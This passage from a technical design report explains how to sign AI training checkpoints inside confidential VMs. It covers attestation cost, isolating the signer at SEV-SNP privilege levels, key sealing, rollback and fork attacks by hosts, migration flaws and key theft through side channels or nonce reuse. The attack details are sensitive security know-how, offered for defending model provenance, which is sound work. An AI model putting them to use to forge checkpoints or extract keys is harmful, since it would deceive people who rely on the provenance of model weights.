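For a training machine, the attestation may also have to include the GPU. Schambach and colleagues, who built EnclaveX, measured an average of 1.16 seconds for a TDX machine with one H200, and 1.18 seconds when they also attested the application. These times include sending the evidence to a verifier and receiving its answer, whereas KNOX's few milliseconds cover only producing the evidence. The EnclaveX times are still somewhat optimistic because the verifier ran on the same host, Intel's certificates were already stored there, and the researchers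 had to skip part of the quote's verification because their processor was a pre-production model.

In the 64-GPU example, the 8 machines can attest in parallel, so the extra time is

200 checkpoints × 1.18 seconds = 236 seconds

or about four minutes in a run of 50 to 100 hours. Each VM has eight GPUs instead of one. Even if this made each attestation eight times as long, the total would be about half an hour, or 1% of the shorter run. The GPUs don't have to wait for it either, since the signing program can request the report while training continues. Hashing a checkpoint takes about 18 seconds, so attestation isn't even the slowest part of signing.

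If the key is attested once, each machine needs one attestation and 200 signatures of about 0.1 milliseconds each, for a total of 1.2 seconds. This saves four minutes compared with attesting each checkpoint separately, but that is a weak reason to choose a design.

Attestation time matters more when a machine signs often. Attesting the CPU and GPU for each of 50,000 training steps would take more than 16 hours, while 50,000 signatures would take 5 seconds. Requesting only a CPU report, which took 6 milliseconds in tests by Weinhold and colleagues, would reduce the total to 5 minutes. But at that speed a machine can produce fewer than 170 reports per second, compared with about 10,000 signatures, so machines need a key to sign the messages they send each other.

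Attesting each checkpoint separately would also take little verification time or storage. *TEE Anchor* adds a check to ordinary TDX verification, and its measurements imply that the ordinary part takes about 14 milliseconds. At that speed, a verifier could check the example's 1,600 reports, one per machine and checkpoint, in 23 seconds. The reports would take up about 2 MB. Publishing new evidence from each machine's eight GPUs every time could add about 105 MB, still very small next to 196 TB of checkpoints.

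### Security and convenience

The best argument for attesting each checkpoint, and the one behind VerifiableFL, is that the VM holds no signing key that a side channel could leak. An attacker who steals a key can still use it after the VM has shut down. If there is no key to steal, the attacker has to control software in the VM while it is running.

Neither design protects against someone who can forge reports. According to Asad and colleagues, the secret extracted from first-generation SEV-SNP chips is enough to forge reports for any TCB version, so on an affected chip, a report that shows recent firmware could still be forged.

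If the chip can be trusted, a new attestation report shows which firmware the machine has now. If the key is attested once, a verifier learns only which version the machine had at launch. This matters little in a run of a few days, but during a run of several months the chip maker may fix a serious flaw, and outsiders will want to know when each machine received the fix.

After an update, the developer also has to collect and publish a new certificate for each chip, which verifiers need because AMD's vendor attestation key changes with the TCB version. If the host updates all 8 machines between checkpoints 90 and 91, that means 8 more certificates. If there is no update, the same 8 certificates cover all 1,600 reports.

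A VM needs the host's cooperation for each new report, but it can sign with its own key without help. An operator could therefore let training continue while blocking the report for one inconvenient checkpoint. Verifiers could tell from the hash links that a statement was missing, but the training program still needs a rule for when it can't get a report. If KNOX can't produce an attestation for an action, it doesn't carry out the action and records that it stopped. A training program could similarly pause until the report arrives.

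Verifiers can work offline in both designs if the developer has saved the certificates. Kettle's checks run entirely on the user's computer and use only the published files. The practical difference is the software people need. If the key is attested once, a verifier checks 8 reports and can then use an ordinary signature tool for every checkpoint. People who don't understand attestation could get the 8 public keys from an auditor they trust. If each checkpoint has its own reports, everyone needs attestation software, or the auditor has to check each new checkpoint for them.

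The membership list identifies machines by their public keys, so it also has to change if the machines have no signing keys. On AMD machines, the list could use the report ID instead.

### Why a new report doesn't reveal a break-in

Two hundred reports generally wouldn't catch an attacker whom a single report at launch would miss, because a takeover after launch doesn't change the measurement.

If an attacker took control of a VM ten hours into the example run, the next report could cover the digest of a different model and still show the expected M, the correct firmware version and the same report ID.

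The extra registers in Intel's TDX don't solve this problem. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild the software in protected environments, AMD's SEV-SNP reports a single measurement, while TDX has five measurement registers, four of which can change while the VM is running. Software in the guest has to add entries to those four. For example, KNOX limits which operating system functions an agent can use, but its quote doesn't directly show that the VM installed these limits. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the limits to one of the runtime registers. This would record what the honest software did before a break-in, but an attacker who then took over a running program would have no reason to record the takeover.

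New reports are therefore useful for showing the current firmware and for tying the hardware's signature to particular checkpoints. The developer has to rely on the software in the VM to prevent or detect break-ins.

### A key renewed at intervals

A developer can combine the two designs by replacing the signing key every so often and attesting each new key. In the example run, each machine could do this after every 20 checkpoints, or every 5 to 10 hours. After checkpoint 60, the renewal would go as follows:

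1. The signing program creates a fourth key pair in protected memory.
2. It adds the hash of statement 60 to the new key's description and requests a report:

   report data = SHA-512( key description 4, including the hash of statement 60 )

3. It signs the new description with the third key, to show that the new key belongs to the same run.
4. The 8 machines check one another's reports and sign a new version of the membership list, which applies from checkpoint 61.
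5. The signing program erases the third private key.

The report in step 2 covers a key and a chain of statements, much like the combined hash in KNOX. Because the statements are hash-linked, the report commits to everything the run has signed so far. It also shows that the guest requested the report after statement 60 existed, even if no outside party was available to supply a nonce.

This protects the older checkpoints even from someone who has stolen a key. A thief with the third key could sign a false statement 50, but its hash wouldn't match the chain that the hardware signed at the next renewal. The thief can't fix this without a new report from the guest. A last report after checkpoint 200 gives the final 20 statements the same protection.

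Each renewal has to create a new key. If the signing program only requested another report for the old key, the report would show the current firmware, but an attacker who had already stolen the key could keep using it. A new key doesn't help if the attacker still controls the VM, since they can copy that key too.

For all 8 machines over the whole run, using the EnclaveX timing and the verification speed above, the three options compare as follows:

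| | One key | Key renewed every 20 checkpoints | Report for each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | 8 | 80 | none |
| Attestation reports | 8 | 88 | 1,600 |
| Attestation time per machine | 1.2 seconds | 13 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Size of the CPU reports | about 10 KB | about 100 KB | about 2 MB |
| Time to check all the reports | 0.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 23 seconds |

A single key is enough for a short job, such as a few hours of fine-tuning, and for a program that signs many times per second. Attesting each output directly is better when a VM produces one important result and then shuts down, as in a build, an audit or the rounding of finished weights. A renewed key is a good compromise for the example run. Downloaders can use ordinary signature tools, and the last hardware-signed report directly covers statement 200, which describes the checkpoint that the developer is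 most likely to release.

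## How is the signer kept out of reach of the training code?

In the example run, the signing program shares each VM with a training script, its many libraries and a GPU driver. Developers change this code often, and few people read all of it. An attacker who gained administrator rights through a flaw in it could copy the private key from the signing program's memory, send that program a false digest, or request an attestation report for their own key. The attested key can be trusted only if no code other than the signing program can request such a report.

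Running the signer under a separate user account helps only as long as the operating system's kernel is sound. SEV-SNP hardware can protect part of a guest even from the guest's own kernel.

### Four privilege levels

An SEV-SNP guest has four VM privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. Each virtual processor runs at one level at a time. A kernel at level 2 still controls its own applications, but it cannot control software at level 0.

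The hardware enforces the levels through the table that records which guest owns each page of memory. As Asad and colleagues explain, every entry has separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. When the guest first accepts a page, only level 0 has access. Code at level 0 can then grant permissions to less privileged levels with an instruction called RMPADJUST, which cannot change the permissions of more privileged levels. If the signing key is on a page that only level 0 can read, an attempt by a compromised kernel at level 2 to read it causes a hardware fault.

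Level 0 usually runs a small program called a Secure VM Service Module, or SVSM. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) defines how an operating system at a less privileged level calls it. The launch measurement M covers the SVSM's code and its starting processor state. The SVSM creates extra virtual processors for the operating system, but not at level 0. The firmware accepts a guest's request to export itself only if the request comes from level 0, so the training code can't copy the VM to another machine that way.

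The firmware gives each guest four communication keys, one for each level, and uses them to tell which level sent a request. According to AMD, a guest can only request a report marked with its own level or a less privileged one, so software at level 2 can't get a report marked 0 or 1. All four keys start out on the same page of guest memory, and the SVSM has to erase the level 0 key before it starts the operating system.

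To keep the SVSM small, a developer could run the signer at level 1 and the training system at level 2. The specification calls only for erasing the level 0 key, so this SVSM would also have to hide the level 1 key from the training system. Otherwise the training code could use that key to request reports marked level 1.

Many guests don't separate their software at all. Lendacky (2024), an AMD engineer, said in the talk *SVSM* that Linux guests on the KVM hypervisor ran at level 0 at the time. In such a guest, the training system's kernel can get reports marked 0. A verifier can therefore learn something from the level only if M identifies an image with an SVSM.

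### One signing request

AMD's specification covers services such as attestation and a virtual TPM, but not checkpoint signing, so the developer would have to add a service for it. With the existing calling convention, a request from one machine could work like this:

1. The training software copies the machine's 122.5 GB from the GPUs into private memory. It writes down where the data is and which step it comes from, and puts the number of the signing call in a processor register.
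2. It sets a "pending" flag in a page that the SVSM can also read, then exits to the hypervisor and asks it to run level 0.
3. The hypervisor switches that virtual processor to level 0. The SVSM first marks the caller's saved state as not runnable, so the host can't resume the caller halfway through.
4. The SVSM checks the flag. If the host started the SVSM without a request, the flag is 0 and the SVSM does nothing.
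5. The SVSM checks that none of the given addresses belong to its own memory. It hashes the data, builds the checkpoint statement and signs it.
6. It stores the result, clears the flag, makes the caller runnable again and asks the hypervisor to return to level 2.
7. The training software reads and clears the flag in a single operation. If the flag was still set, the SVSM never ran, and the training software has to try again.

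The flag is needed because the hypervisor carries out both switches. A hostile host can block a signature by not running the SVSM, but it can't forge a request or make a skipped call look finished.

The third step stops only the processor that made the call, so the VM's other processors could change the data while the SVSM hashes it. To prevent this, the SVSM can use RMPADJUST to remove level 2's write permission until the hash is finished. The 122.5 GB fill about 58,000 pages of 2 MB, or 30 million pages of 4 KB, so the training software should use the larger pages.

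Hashing everything in one call would tie up a processor for a long time. The convention allows the SVSM to return partway through with a code that means "call again". With the 64 MB chunks from the Merkle tree, a machine would make about 1,900 calls per checkpoint. Lendacky stresses that switches between levels must be fast, because guests also depend on the SVSM for memory and interrupts. Speed matters less here, since even a full extra millisecond per call would add only about two seconds in total.

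### Being told a digest or computing it

A protected key can still be used to sign a false statement. If the SVSM signs any digest it receives, as SecretVM's signing server signs any text, its signature certifies only that software at level 2 supplied the digest.

If the SVSM reads and hashes the data itself, the attacker must load the whole false checkpoint into the VM's memory. This is a small obstacle, since 122.5 GB takes about 10 seconds to transfer over a 100-gigabit link. This approach mainly protects against mistakes in non-malicious software, such as hashing files after the host could have changed them.

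To tie the data to training, the signer also has to control what can enter the training environment:

| What the signer does | What its signature shows | What an attacker in the training code can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a digest it receives | Training code in this VM supplied the digest | Send the digest of any file |
| Hashes the data in memory | This data was in the VM when the signer hashed it | Load weights from elsewhere |
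| Hashes the data and admits only approved inputs | The data came from a job that had only those inputs | Produce a harmful model from the approved inputs |

In the last case, the approved inputs would include the dataset, the starting checkpoint and the gradients from the other seven machines. The signer would have to check each input before the training code could use it. The gradients are the hardest to check because they arrive at every step.

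Moving the hashing into the signer adds little computation, because some program in the VM has to hash the checkpoint anyway. But the signer needs enough processor time to hash at a reasonable speed. In *Full Trust Alchemist*, Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) checked a 2,641 MB file system in 2.63 seconds on an SEV-SNP machine, or about 1 GB per second. At that rate, hashing 122.5 GB would take two minutes. That is longer than the 18 seconds estimated earlier for a machine that hashes in parallel, but it still fits easily between checkpoints.

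Even a signer that relies on the training code for its digests limits the damage from a break-in. It should keep the job identifier, the configuration hash, the sequence number and the hash of the previous statement in its own memory, and accept only the remaining fields from outside. An attacker who took over the training software at checkpoint 73 could then get a false statement 73 signed. Unlike an attacker who had stolen the key, they couldn't get a second version of it signed, replace statements 1 to 72, or sign anything after the VM had shut down.

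### A virtual TPM as the signer

A developer who doesn't want to write a new service can use a virtual TPM, which some SVSMs already include. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik, in *Unifying Confidential Attestation*, suggest creating a new one for each guest and putting the hash of its public key in the attestation evidence. AMD's specification has a call for this. The operating system supplies a nonce, and the SVSM requests a level 0 report with

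report data = SHA-512( nonce ‖ services manifest )

The services manifest is the SVSM's list of its own services, and the virtual TPM's entry contains its public key. Linux has let guest software make this request since version 6.10, according to a commit by Linus Torvalds. The training code can therefore obtain level 0 reports, but the SVSM writes the part that identifies the key.

A careless verifier could still accept the wrong key, because the specification doesn't fix the nonce's length. Much like in the attack with the 64-byte nonce, an attacker could append a false manifest to the verifier's nonce, and the SVSM would then add the real manifest after it. A given SVSM program must always arrange its manifest the same way, so the verifier can prevent this by rejecting manifests with an unexpected length or layout.

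The March 2026 revision made virtual TPMs more useful for published evidence. The older manifest format lists only the endorsement key, which TPMs normally use for decryption, so a verifier has to carry out a further exchange with the running TPM to link a signing key to it. The new format can list the signing keys, so someone who downloads a checkpoint years later can establish that link from the files alone.

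A virtual TPM usually signs digests that other software gives it, so it protects the key but has the same weakness as the first design in the table. It can also hash data itself, but a TPM command typically carries only about a kilobyte, so each machine would need roughly 120 million commands per checkpoint.

Galanou and colleagues raise two other objections. The first is that virtual TPMs often run outside the guest, where the cloud company controls them, but this doesn't apply to a virtual TPM in an SVSM. The second is that putting one in an SVSM requires changes to the guest's software that standard cloud products may not support. This matters more to a developer who rents machines than to one who runs its own data center.

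### Other ways to separate the signer

Intel's closest equivalent to privilege levels is TD partitioning. Inside a TDX guest, a small program acts as a hypervisor for up to three nested VMs and decides what memory each can use. The signer would run in the small program and the training system in a nested VM. A TDX quote describes the guest as a whole and has no field for a privilege level, so a verifier has to read the small program's source code to confirm that it doesn't let nested VMs obtain quotes with contents they choose.

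Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik suggest another trusted VM for hardware without privilege levels. The signer would have its own memory and measurement, and its image could stay the same while the developer changed the training code every week. Because the VM would run few programs, a verifier could also be fairly sure which one requested the report.

The drawback is that two SEV-SNP guests can't share a private page. To let the signer hash the checkpoint itself, the training VM has to encrypt all 122.5 GB and copy it to the signer's VM through memory that the host can read. The signer must also attest the training VM before accepting data from it. Otherwise, the operator can connect an ordinary machine to a genuine signer and have any weights signed.

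A developer can also confine the training job instead of moving the signer. *Attestable Builds* (2025), by Hugenroth and colleagues, does this for compiling software. A trusted program in the protected environment runs the untrusted build in a sandbox, a container with restricted access to the rest of the system. The build can run any script but can't request its own attestation.

For training, the sandbox would have access to the GPUs and read-only access to the dataset, but no access to the reporting device or the open internet. The program outside the sandbox would collect each checkpoint, hash it and sign the statement. This works on any confidential VM and needs few changes to the training code. However, the job and the signer share a kernel, and the job needs constant access to the GPU driver, a large and complicated part of that kernel. An attacker who found a flaw in the driver could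 escape from the sandbox and read the key. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the key at level 0 and running the sandbox at level 2.

### Which program filled in report data?

On AMD machines, the privilege level in an attestation report narrows down which program chose the report data, but any program at that level with access to the reporting interface could have done so.

With a virtual TPM and a log of loaded programs, a verifier can confirm that the chip is genuine and that the VM loaded the expected software. But if the boot record has no reference to the signing key or the report data, any of the loaded programs could have created the key and requested the report.

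The signing program can address this by collecting the missing information in an evidence bundle E and committing to all of it:

report data = H( E )

The bundle contains:

- the verifier's nonce, the boot parameters and the expected launch measurement
- the log of loaded programs and the virtual TPM's register values
- the signing program's public key
- the public key of a small certificate authority inside the VM, and its signature on the signing program's key

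Once the hash matches, the verifier checks that the log includes the approved signing program and that the certificate authority certified that program's key.

Hashing the bundle isn't enough if the training code can request reports. A malicious library could copy the genuine log and register values, create its own certificate authority and certify its own key, and the hash of that bundle would match too. To prevent this, the VM should record the real authority's public key in a virtual TPM register before it loads any training code. The authority should then certify the signing program's key and erase its own private key. The library can't undo the register entry, so a verifier who compares the authority's key with the register will reject the false bundle.

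### Recording software that loads after boot

Training jobs often install or load packages after the VM has started and the hardware has computed M. The log in the evidence bundle can cover these packages. Linux has a component for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as programs open or run them.

Galanou and colleagues built such a system for software builds and for VMs that several customers share. A start-up program checks the main file system against a hash that M covers. A recorder then collects IMA's entries and watches for particular events, such as a build downloading source code. A separate reporter creates a key pair, has the hardware attest the public key, and signs the collected evidence together with the verifier's nonce. Preparing a small evidence package took about 12 milliseconds, including 5 for a new hardware report.

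IMA slowed some builds considerably because it records file access across the whole system:

| Software built | Builds running at once | Slowdown from IMA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 8 | 3.4% |
| OpenSSL | 64 | 58% |
| Linux kernel | 1 | about 5% |
| Linux kernel | 64 | 62% |

A training job would probably slow down less, since it loads most of its programs once and then runs for days. The developer should exclude the dataset from the log, because the kernel may otherwise hash every data file the job opens. Galanou and colleagues leave machine learning workloads to future work, so the actual slowdown is unknown.

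Their system protects the recorder and its files with small checking programs in the kernel. One allows only a single approved process to change these programs, and another controls who can open the protected directories. A checkpoint signer would also need protection against other processes reading its memory. All these defenses depend on the kernel, so an attacker who takes it over can disable them and rewrite the log.

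Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, keep the means of checking the log in a more privileged place. Their system also records software builds, but the virtual TPM runs in an SVSM at level 0. For each new log entry, the kernel has the virtual TPM update a register:

new value = H( old value ‖ hash of the log entry )

An attacker who later controls the kernel can stop recording or add false entries, but can't remove earlier ones without causing a mismatch with the register.

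Muto and Suzaki tested the system on four open-source projects with between 60 and 1,534 files. It exposed both attacks they tried, an unapproved compiler and a falsified list of software components. Building took 80 to 97% of the total time, and IMA's extra hashing took most of the rest. Muto and Suzaki recommend the system for release builds rather than everyday development. In a training run, a developer could use the same method to record every package the job loads, and put the current register value in each checkpoint statement. If a package loaded between checkpoints 72 and 73, the value in statement 73 would differ from the one in statement 72, and a reviewer could look up the package in the log.

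## What happens to the key when the job restarts?

Long training runs crash. Suppose a power failure stops all 8 machines in the example run at step 40,100, 100 steps after checkpoint 160. The checkpoint files are still on disk, and repeating the lost steps takes only 6 to 12 minutes. But each signing key existed only in its VM's memory, so all 8 keys are gone. If only one machine had failed, the other seven could have admitted a replacement, but here none are left to do so.

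The developer can plan for this in three ways:

| | Seal the key to disk | Get the key from a service | Create a new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key after the restart | same | same | new, linked to the old one |
| Where the job can restart | on the same chips | on any approved machine | on any approved machine |
| Who could recover the old private key | a matching VM on the same chip | the service and any VM it approves | nobody |

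### Sealing on SEV-SNP

To seal its signing key, a guest encrypts it under a second key that the hardware will derive again only for a matching machine, software or both. On SEV-SNP, the guest asks the Secure Processor for this second key with a request that the Linux kernel documentation lists as SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY. The guest chooses what goes into the key, within limits set by AMD's firmware specification:

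| Field | Choices | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | the vendor attestation key or a "VM root key" | The first ties the result to one chip. A migration agent can supply the second, so the result can follow the guest to another machine, but the agent can compute it too. |
| Guest fields | any of the launch policy, image ID, family ID, measurement, guest version and TCB version | A guest with a different value in a selected field gets a different key. |
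| Privilege level | the caller's own level or a less privileged one | Training code at level 2 can't derive a level 0 key. |
| Guest version | up to the version declared at launch | An image with a lower version can't derive the key. |
| TCB version | up to the version the host has committed to | A machine with older firmware can't derive the key. |

At launch, the signing program creates its signing key as usual. It then requests a key derived from the vendor attestation key, the measurement, the launch policy and level 0. It encrypts the signing key with this derived key and writes the result to disk. After the power failure, each VM starts from the same image on the same machine, derives the same key and decrypts the file. It can then load checkpoint 160 and sign statement 161 with the old signing key. It should also request a new attestation report for that key, since the firmware may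 have changed.

The program can also compute the signing key directly from the derived key, so there is no file to lose. Singh (2022), an AMD engineer, suggested a similar scheme in an email to Linux kernel developers, in which a guest would use the derived key to produce a lasting identity key and put that key's fingerprint in report data. In a training run, the program should include the job identifier in the calculation, or every run of the same image on that chip would have the same signing key.

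### Mistakes in choosing the fields

The worst mistake is to select no guest fields. Peter Gonda of Google asked whether two guests on one machine would then get the same key, and Singh agreed that they would. A shared key could help guests that want to communicate, but it would leave a sealed signing key unprotected. The operator could start their own VM on the same chip, derive the same key, open the sealed file and sign any weights they liked. Selecting only the image and family IDs is no better, because the operator can copy these labels to another image.

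Selecting the measurement but not the launch policy leaves another gap. The policy controls whether the host may debug the guest, and the measurement doesn't cover that setting. So an operator could launch the correct image with debugging allowed, let it unseal the signing key, and read the key from memory.

Deriving the key from too many inputs can lock the developer out of the sealed file. If the key depends on the measurement, a new image with a security fix can't open the old file. If the program always requests a key for the current TCB version, a firmware update also makes the file unreadable. The program can avoid the firmware problem by recording the TCB version next to the sealed file and requesting a key for that version after a restart. Leaving the version out of the derivation would also keep the file readable, but might let a machine with old, flawed firmware open it.

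A firmware update could still cause problems, because the vendor attestation key depends on the TCB version. A developer should test restarting the job after an update before relying on sealing for a long run.

Sealing also makes it hard to destroy a key. The signing program can erase its private key after the last checkpoint, but the operator may have kept the sealed file. A year later, the operator could boot the same image on the same chip and recover the key inside a VM. If someone had found a flaw in that image by then, the operator could exploit the flaw to extract the key and sign false statements.

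### Sealing on TDX

Whether a TDX guest can seal data depends on the version. Flashbots' *Loose SEAL*, a 2025 post about building crash-tolerant applications, reports that TDX lacks the sealing feature of Intel's older SGX. Flashbots works around this with an SGX enclave on the same machine:

1. The VM creates a temporary key pair and sends the enclave a quote with the public key in report data.
2. The enclave verifies the quote and compares platform identifiers to check that the VM is on the same machine.
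3. It derives a key from its own SGX sealing key and the VM's measurements.
4. It encrypts this key to the VM's public key and returns it with a quote containing the hash of the encrypted key.
5. The VM verifies that quote and the hash, then decrypts the key.

Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* describes a similar helper for TDX machines that earn payments through a blockchain. In slightly simplified notation, the derived key is

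key = SHA-256( enclave's sealing key ‖ hash of VM's measurements ‖ hash of TDX version data ‖ SHA-256(key name) )

Cocoon's key depends on the version data, so an update to Intel's TDX software changes it. Flashbots' design avoids this by using only the VM's measurements. In both designs, the VM has to check the enclave's measurement, or the host could substitute a fake helper that keeps a copy of every key.

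If the CPU fails, Cocoon's key is lost for good. As a fallback, Cocoon suggests that some machines could use a key known to their owner. If checkpoints were signed with such a key, the developer could sign anything.

Intel (2026) now defines native sealing in the May 2026 specification of the TDX module, the software that manages TDX guests. A guest calls TDG.MR.KEY.GET and chooses which measurements, settings and version numbers to include. The feature is optional, so the guest has to check whether its module supports it. Flashbots' statement is out of date for modules with the feature, but a guest on an older module still needs a helper or another approach. Cocoon uses its helper because TDX 1.5 has no native sealing.

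TDX's runtime measurement registers can help keep the sealing key away from the training code. The signing program can request a key that depends on one of these registers, then add an entry to the register before it starts the training code. Any later request from the training code gives a different key, whether or not it includes the register.

### Getting the key from a service

A key service stores the signing key outside the VMs and sends it only to VMs with an approved measurement. After the power failure, each new VM creates a temporary encryption key and requests an attestation report that covers this key and the service's nonce. The service checks the report, encrypts the signing key to the temporary key and sends it. The job can then restart on different machines, even if the old ones are beyond repair.

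The drawback is that whoever controls the service can sign checkpoints. If the developer controls it, a verifier must again trust the developer's word. The service could run in its own confidential VM, but it would need a way to survive its own crashes, for example by keeping copies on several machines.

Nikolaichuk (2026), in *Trusted Artifact Provenance (TAP)*, proposes rules for a service of this kind in an individual IETF draft. The draft is about releasing keys that decrypt stored data, such as model weights, and not about signing keys. Its main requirements would suit both:

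- The service or a party it trusts chooses a nonce of at least 16 bytes, and the service never accepts the same one twice.
- The service compares the whole measurement and normally refuses VMs in debug mode.
- It sends the key only over a connection tied to the VM that it checked.
- It writes a signed record of each decision to an append-only log, including refusals, and does so before it sends any key.
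- If any step fails, it doesn't release the key.

An approval covers only one running VM. After a restart, the VM has to attest again, even if its software hasn't changed. In the example, an auditor would expect the log to show eight releases after the power failure, and a ninth would need an explanation.

Nikolaichuk's prototype sealed a copy of the Llama 3.2 3B model and restored it byte for byte between Ohio and Ireland. But as of August 2026, its code for verifying attestation evidence was a placeholder, and none of the 26 pieces of evidence collected in tests contained a nonce from a verifier. The tests therefore show that the steps work together, but not that the system would keep an attacker out.

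For checkpoints, it's safer to use such a service only for decryption keys and let each VM create its own signing key. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret has to encrypt the checkpoint files and needs the decryption key to survive a crash. If the service leaked that key, an attacker could read the weights but couldn't forge a checkpoint statement.

### Old checkpoints and duplicate VMs

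A sealed file shows that matching software wrote it, but not that it's the latest one, so an operator can restart the job from an older state, which is called a rollback. Suppose the operator dislikes how the run went after checkpoint 120. After the power failure, they give the VMs checkpoint 120 with the files saved at that point and hide everything newer. The files decrypt correctly and the old statements are valid, so the VMs resume training from there and sign a second statement 121.

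The operator could also fork the run by copying the sealed files and starting two VMs on each chip, since all the VMs could unseal the same signing keys. The operator could then publish whichever model did better on a test, without mentioning the other.

To prevent this, the VMs need a record of the latest state, kept where the operator can't reset it. Cocoon states that its protocol prevents replay, but this applies only to old requests to the enclave. The protocol doesn't stop the host from supplying an old disk.

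The VM can detect an old sealed file by using a counter that only goes up, such as one in a physical TPM. It writes the next counter value into the file and then raises the counter. After a restart, it rejects a file with an older value. The VM writes the file first because a crash after raising the counter would otherwise leave no usable file. It must also accept a file that is one step ahead of the counter, in case it crashed between the two operations. If the VM also raises the counter at every start, starting a second copy changes the count the first copy expects, and the first copy can stop at its next save. The operator may own the TPM, so the VM also has to check that it's using the same one as before.

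Several machines can also keep records of one another's latest state. Flashbots points to ROTE, a rollback protection protocol, as an example. In the 64-GPU run, if one of the eight machines restarted, the other seven could supply the record of which checkpoint was the latest. If a power failure stops all eight, someone outside the run has to provide this information.

A public log is a good place to record the latest checkpoint statement. The VMs send each statement to the log and wait for a signed receipt. After a restart, they send a nonce and request the latest statement for "run-70b-01". The log's operator signs the answer together with the nonce, so the training operator can't replay an old answer. If two groups of VMs submit different versions of statement 161, the log accepts only the first. The host can block the connection and stop the run, but it can't make the VMs accept an older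 checkpoint as the latest.

Nikolaichuk warns that anyone with sole control of a log can show different versions of it to different people. Independent witnesses should therefore sign the log's current state at regular intervals.

A key service could keep the same record, but it would also have to countersign every checkpoint statement and stop countersigning for the old VM once it had approved a new one. Refusing to release the signing key a second time isn't enough, because the old VM may still be running with its copy.

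### Handing over to a new key

For the example run, creating new signing keys is the best choice. The developer doesn't need the same chips, and no copy of an old private key has to exist anywhere. After the power failure, each VM does the following:

1. It creates a new signing key in protected memory.
2. It gets the latest statement from the public log and verifies it using the old public keys, attestation reports and membership list.
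3. It loads its 122.5 GB of checkpoint 160 into protected memory, hashes the data again and compares the result with the signed digest.
4. It adds the hash of statement 160 to the new key's description and requests a report for the key, as in a planned renewal.
5. It checks the other seven machines' reports, and all eight sign a new membership list.
6. It signs a handover statement with its new key.

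The handover statement for one machine could have these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "key-handover" |
| Job identifier | "run-70b-01" |
| Old public key | 32 bytes |
| New public key | 32 bytes |
| Hash of the last statement | hash of statement 160 |
| Checkpoint digest | digest of checkpoint 160 |
| Step | 40,000 |

Statement 161 then includes the hash of statement 160 and a hash of the eight handover statements, so a reader can follow the chain across the restart and see why the signing keys changed.

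Hashing the checkpoint again takes 18 seconds to 2 minutes per machine at the speeds estimated earlier, which is less time than repeating the lost steps would take. Each full restart also adds 8 attestation reports for verifiers to check.

In a planned key renewal, the old key signs the new key's description. After a crash, the old key no longer exists, so only the new key can sign the handover. The handover therefore shows that approved software continued from checkpoint 160, but not that the old VMs' keys authorized the new ones. An operator could start a second group of VMs and get a second valid handover. To prevent this, the public log must accept only one handover per machine for each restart. If the developer knows about a shutdown in advance, they can start the new VMs first and have the old keys sign the new ones.

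The handover also works when the restart includes a software update, as long as the verifier accepts both measurements. The original job configuration could name an auditor who must approve new images, so that the operator can't choose just any image. Every checkpoint statement already contains the configuration's hash, so the developer can't change this rule later without detection.

### Live migration

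A cloud company sometimes moves a running VM to another machine, for example to repair the first one. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on TDX. A "migration TD" on each machine checks the other machine's platform against a policy, and the two TDs exchange keys. Intel's TDX module encrypts the guest's memory for the transfer. Only one copy of the guest may run at a time.

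When the VM migrates, the signing key moves with the rest of the memory, so the VM can keep signing without a handover. But according to Intel, a guest that requests its sealing key after a migration gets a different key from before. If the VM crashed on the new machine, it couldn't open the copy of the signing key that it had sealed on the old one. The guest isn't told about the move, so a signing program that uses sealing should request the sealing key again and write a new sealed copy at every checkpoint.

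Migration gives an attacker another way to reach the signing key. Swidowski and colleagues found that a malicious host could interrupt the transfer and call a different setup function with debugging switched on and one invalid setting. The function failed but left debugging on, so the host could resume the transfer and read the guest's memory. A verifier who had only the report from launch would see nothing wrong. Intel has fixed the flaw, but until the fix is fully deployed, Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check in the attestation report that migration is disabled. A training job can leave migration disabled and restart from a checkpoint when a machine needs repairs.

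## How can the key be exposed, and what follows?

Someone who steals a machine's signing key can use any computer to sign false checkpoint statements for one run. Stealing a chip's vendor attestation key lets them forge attestation reports for software that never ran. If the signature algorithm fails, they can forge signatures without stealing a key.

| What the attacker has | What they can forge | What ends the forgery |
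|---|---|---|
| One machine's signing key | That machine's signatures for one run | Verifiers stop accepting the key |
| A chip's vendor attestation key | Reports for any software, naming that chip and firmware version | A firmware update, which gives the chip a new key |
| The root secret behind that key | Reports for any software, naming that chip and any firmware version | Verifiers stop accepting the chip |
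| A practical attack on the algorithm | Any signature that uses the algorithm | Everyone replaces the algorithm |

Neither the example's checkpoint statements nor AMD's reports have a date field, so a thief can sign a statement today and present it as a year old. A key theft therefore casts doubt on checkpoints from before it as well as after.

### How a signing key leaks

A software flaw or a careless backup can expose the key even if the processor works as intended. The processor can also leak the key through a side channel. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes one such attack, Skyfall, in which researchers read leftover data about a confidential VM from the processor's cache. They recovered a disk encryption key from a test VM after changing its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. AMD's microcode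 fix is dated August 12, 2026, and AMD planned to send server makers the matching firmware in November.

A checkpoint signer uses its key only briefly. At the 0.1 milliseconds per signature that Duddu and colleagues measured, 200 signatures take about 20 milliseconds. This brevity offers limited protection because a hostile host can pause the VM at any time, and the Skyfall researchers expect that a real attacker could step a VM forward until the key reaches the registers.

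Poor randomness can also expose the key. ECDSA needs a secret random number for every signature, called a signing nonce (unrelated to the verifier's nonce). If a program uses the same signing nonce for two different statements, anyone with both signatures can calculate the private key. Ed25519 computes the signing nonce from the message and a secret part of the key, so a faulty random number generator can't cause a repeat. The program still needs good randomness when it creates the key. An attacker who can cause calculation errors may also learn the key by comparing a faulty signature with a correct one, so the program should verify each signature before releasing it.

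### Short-lived keys and erasure

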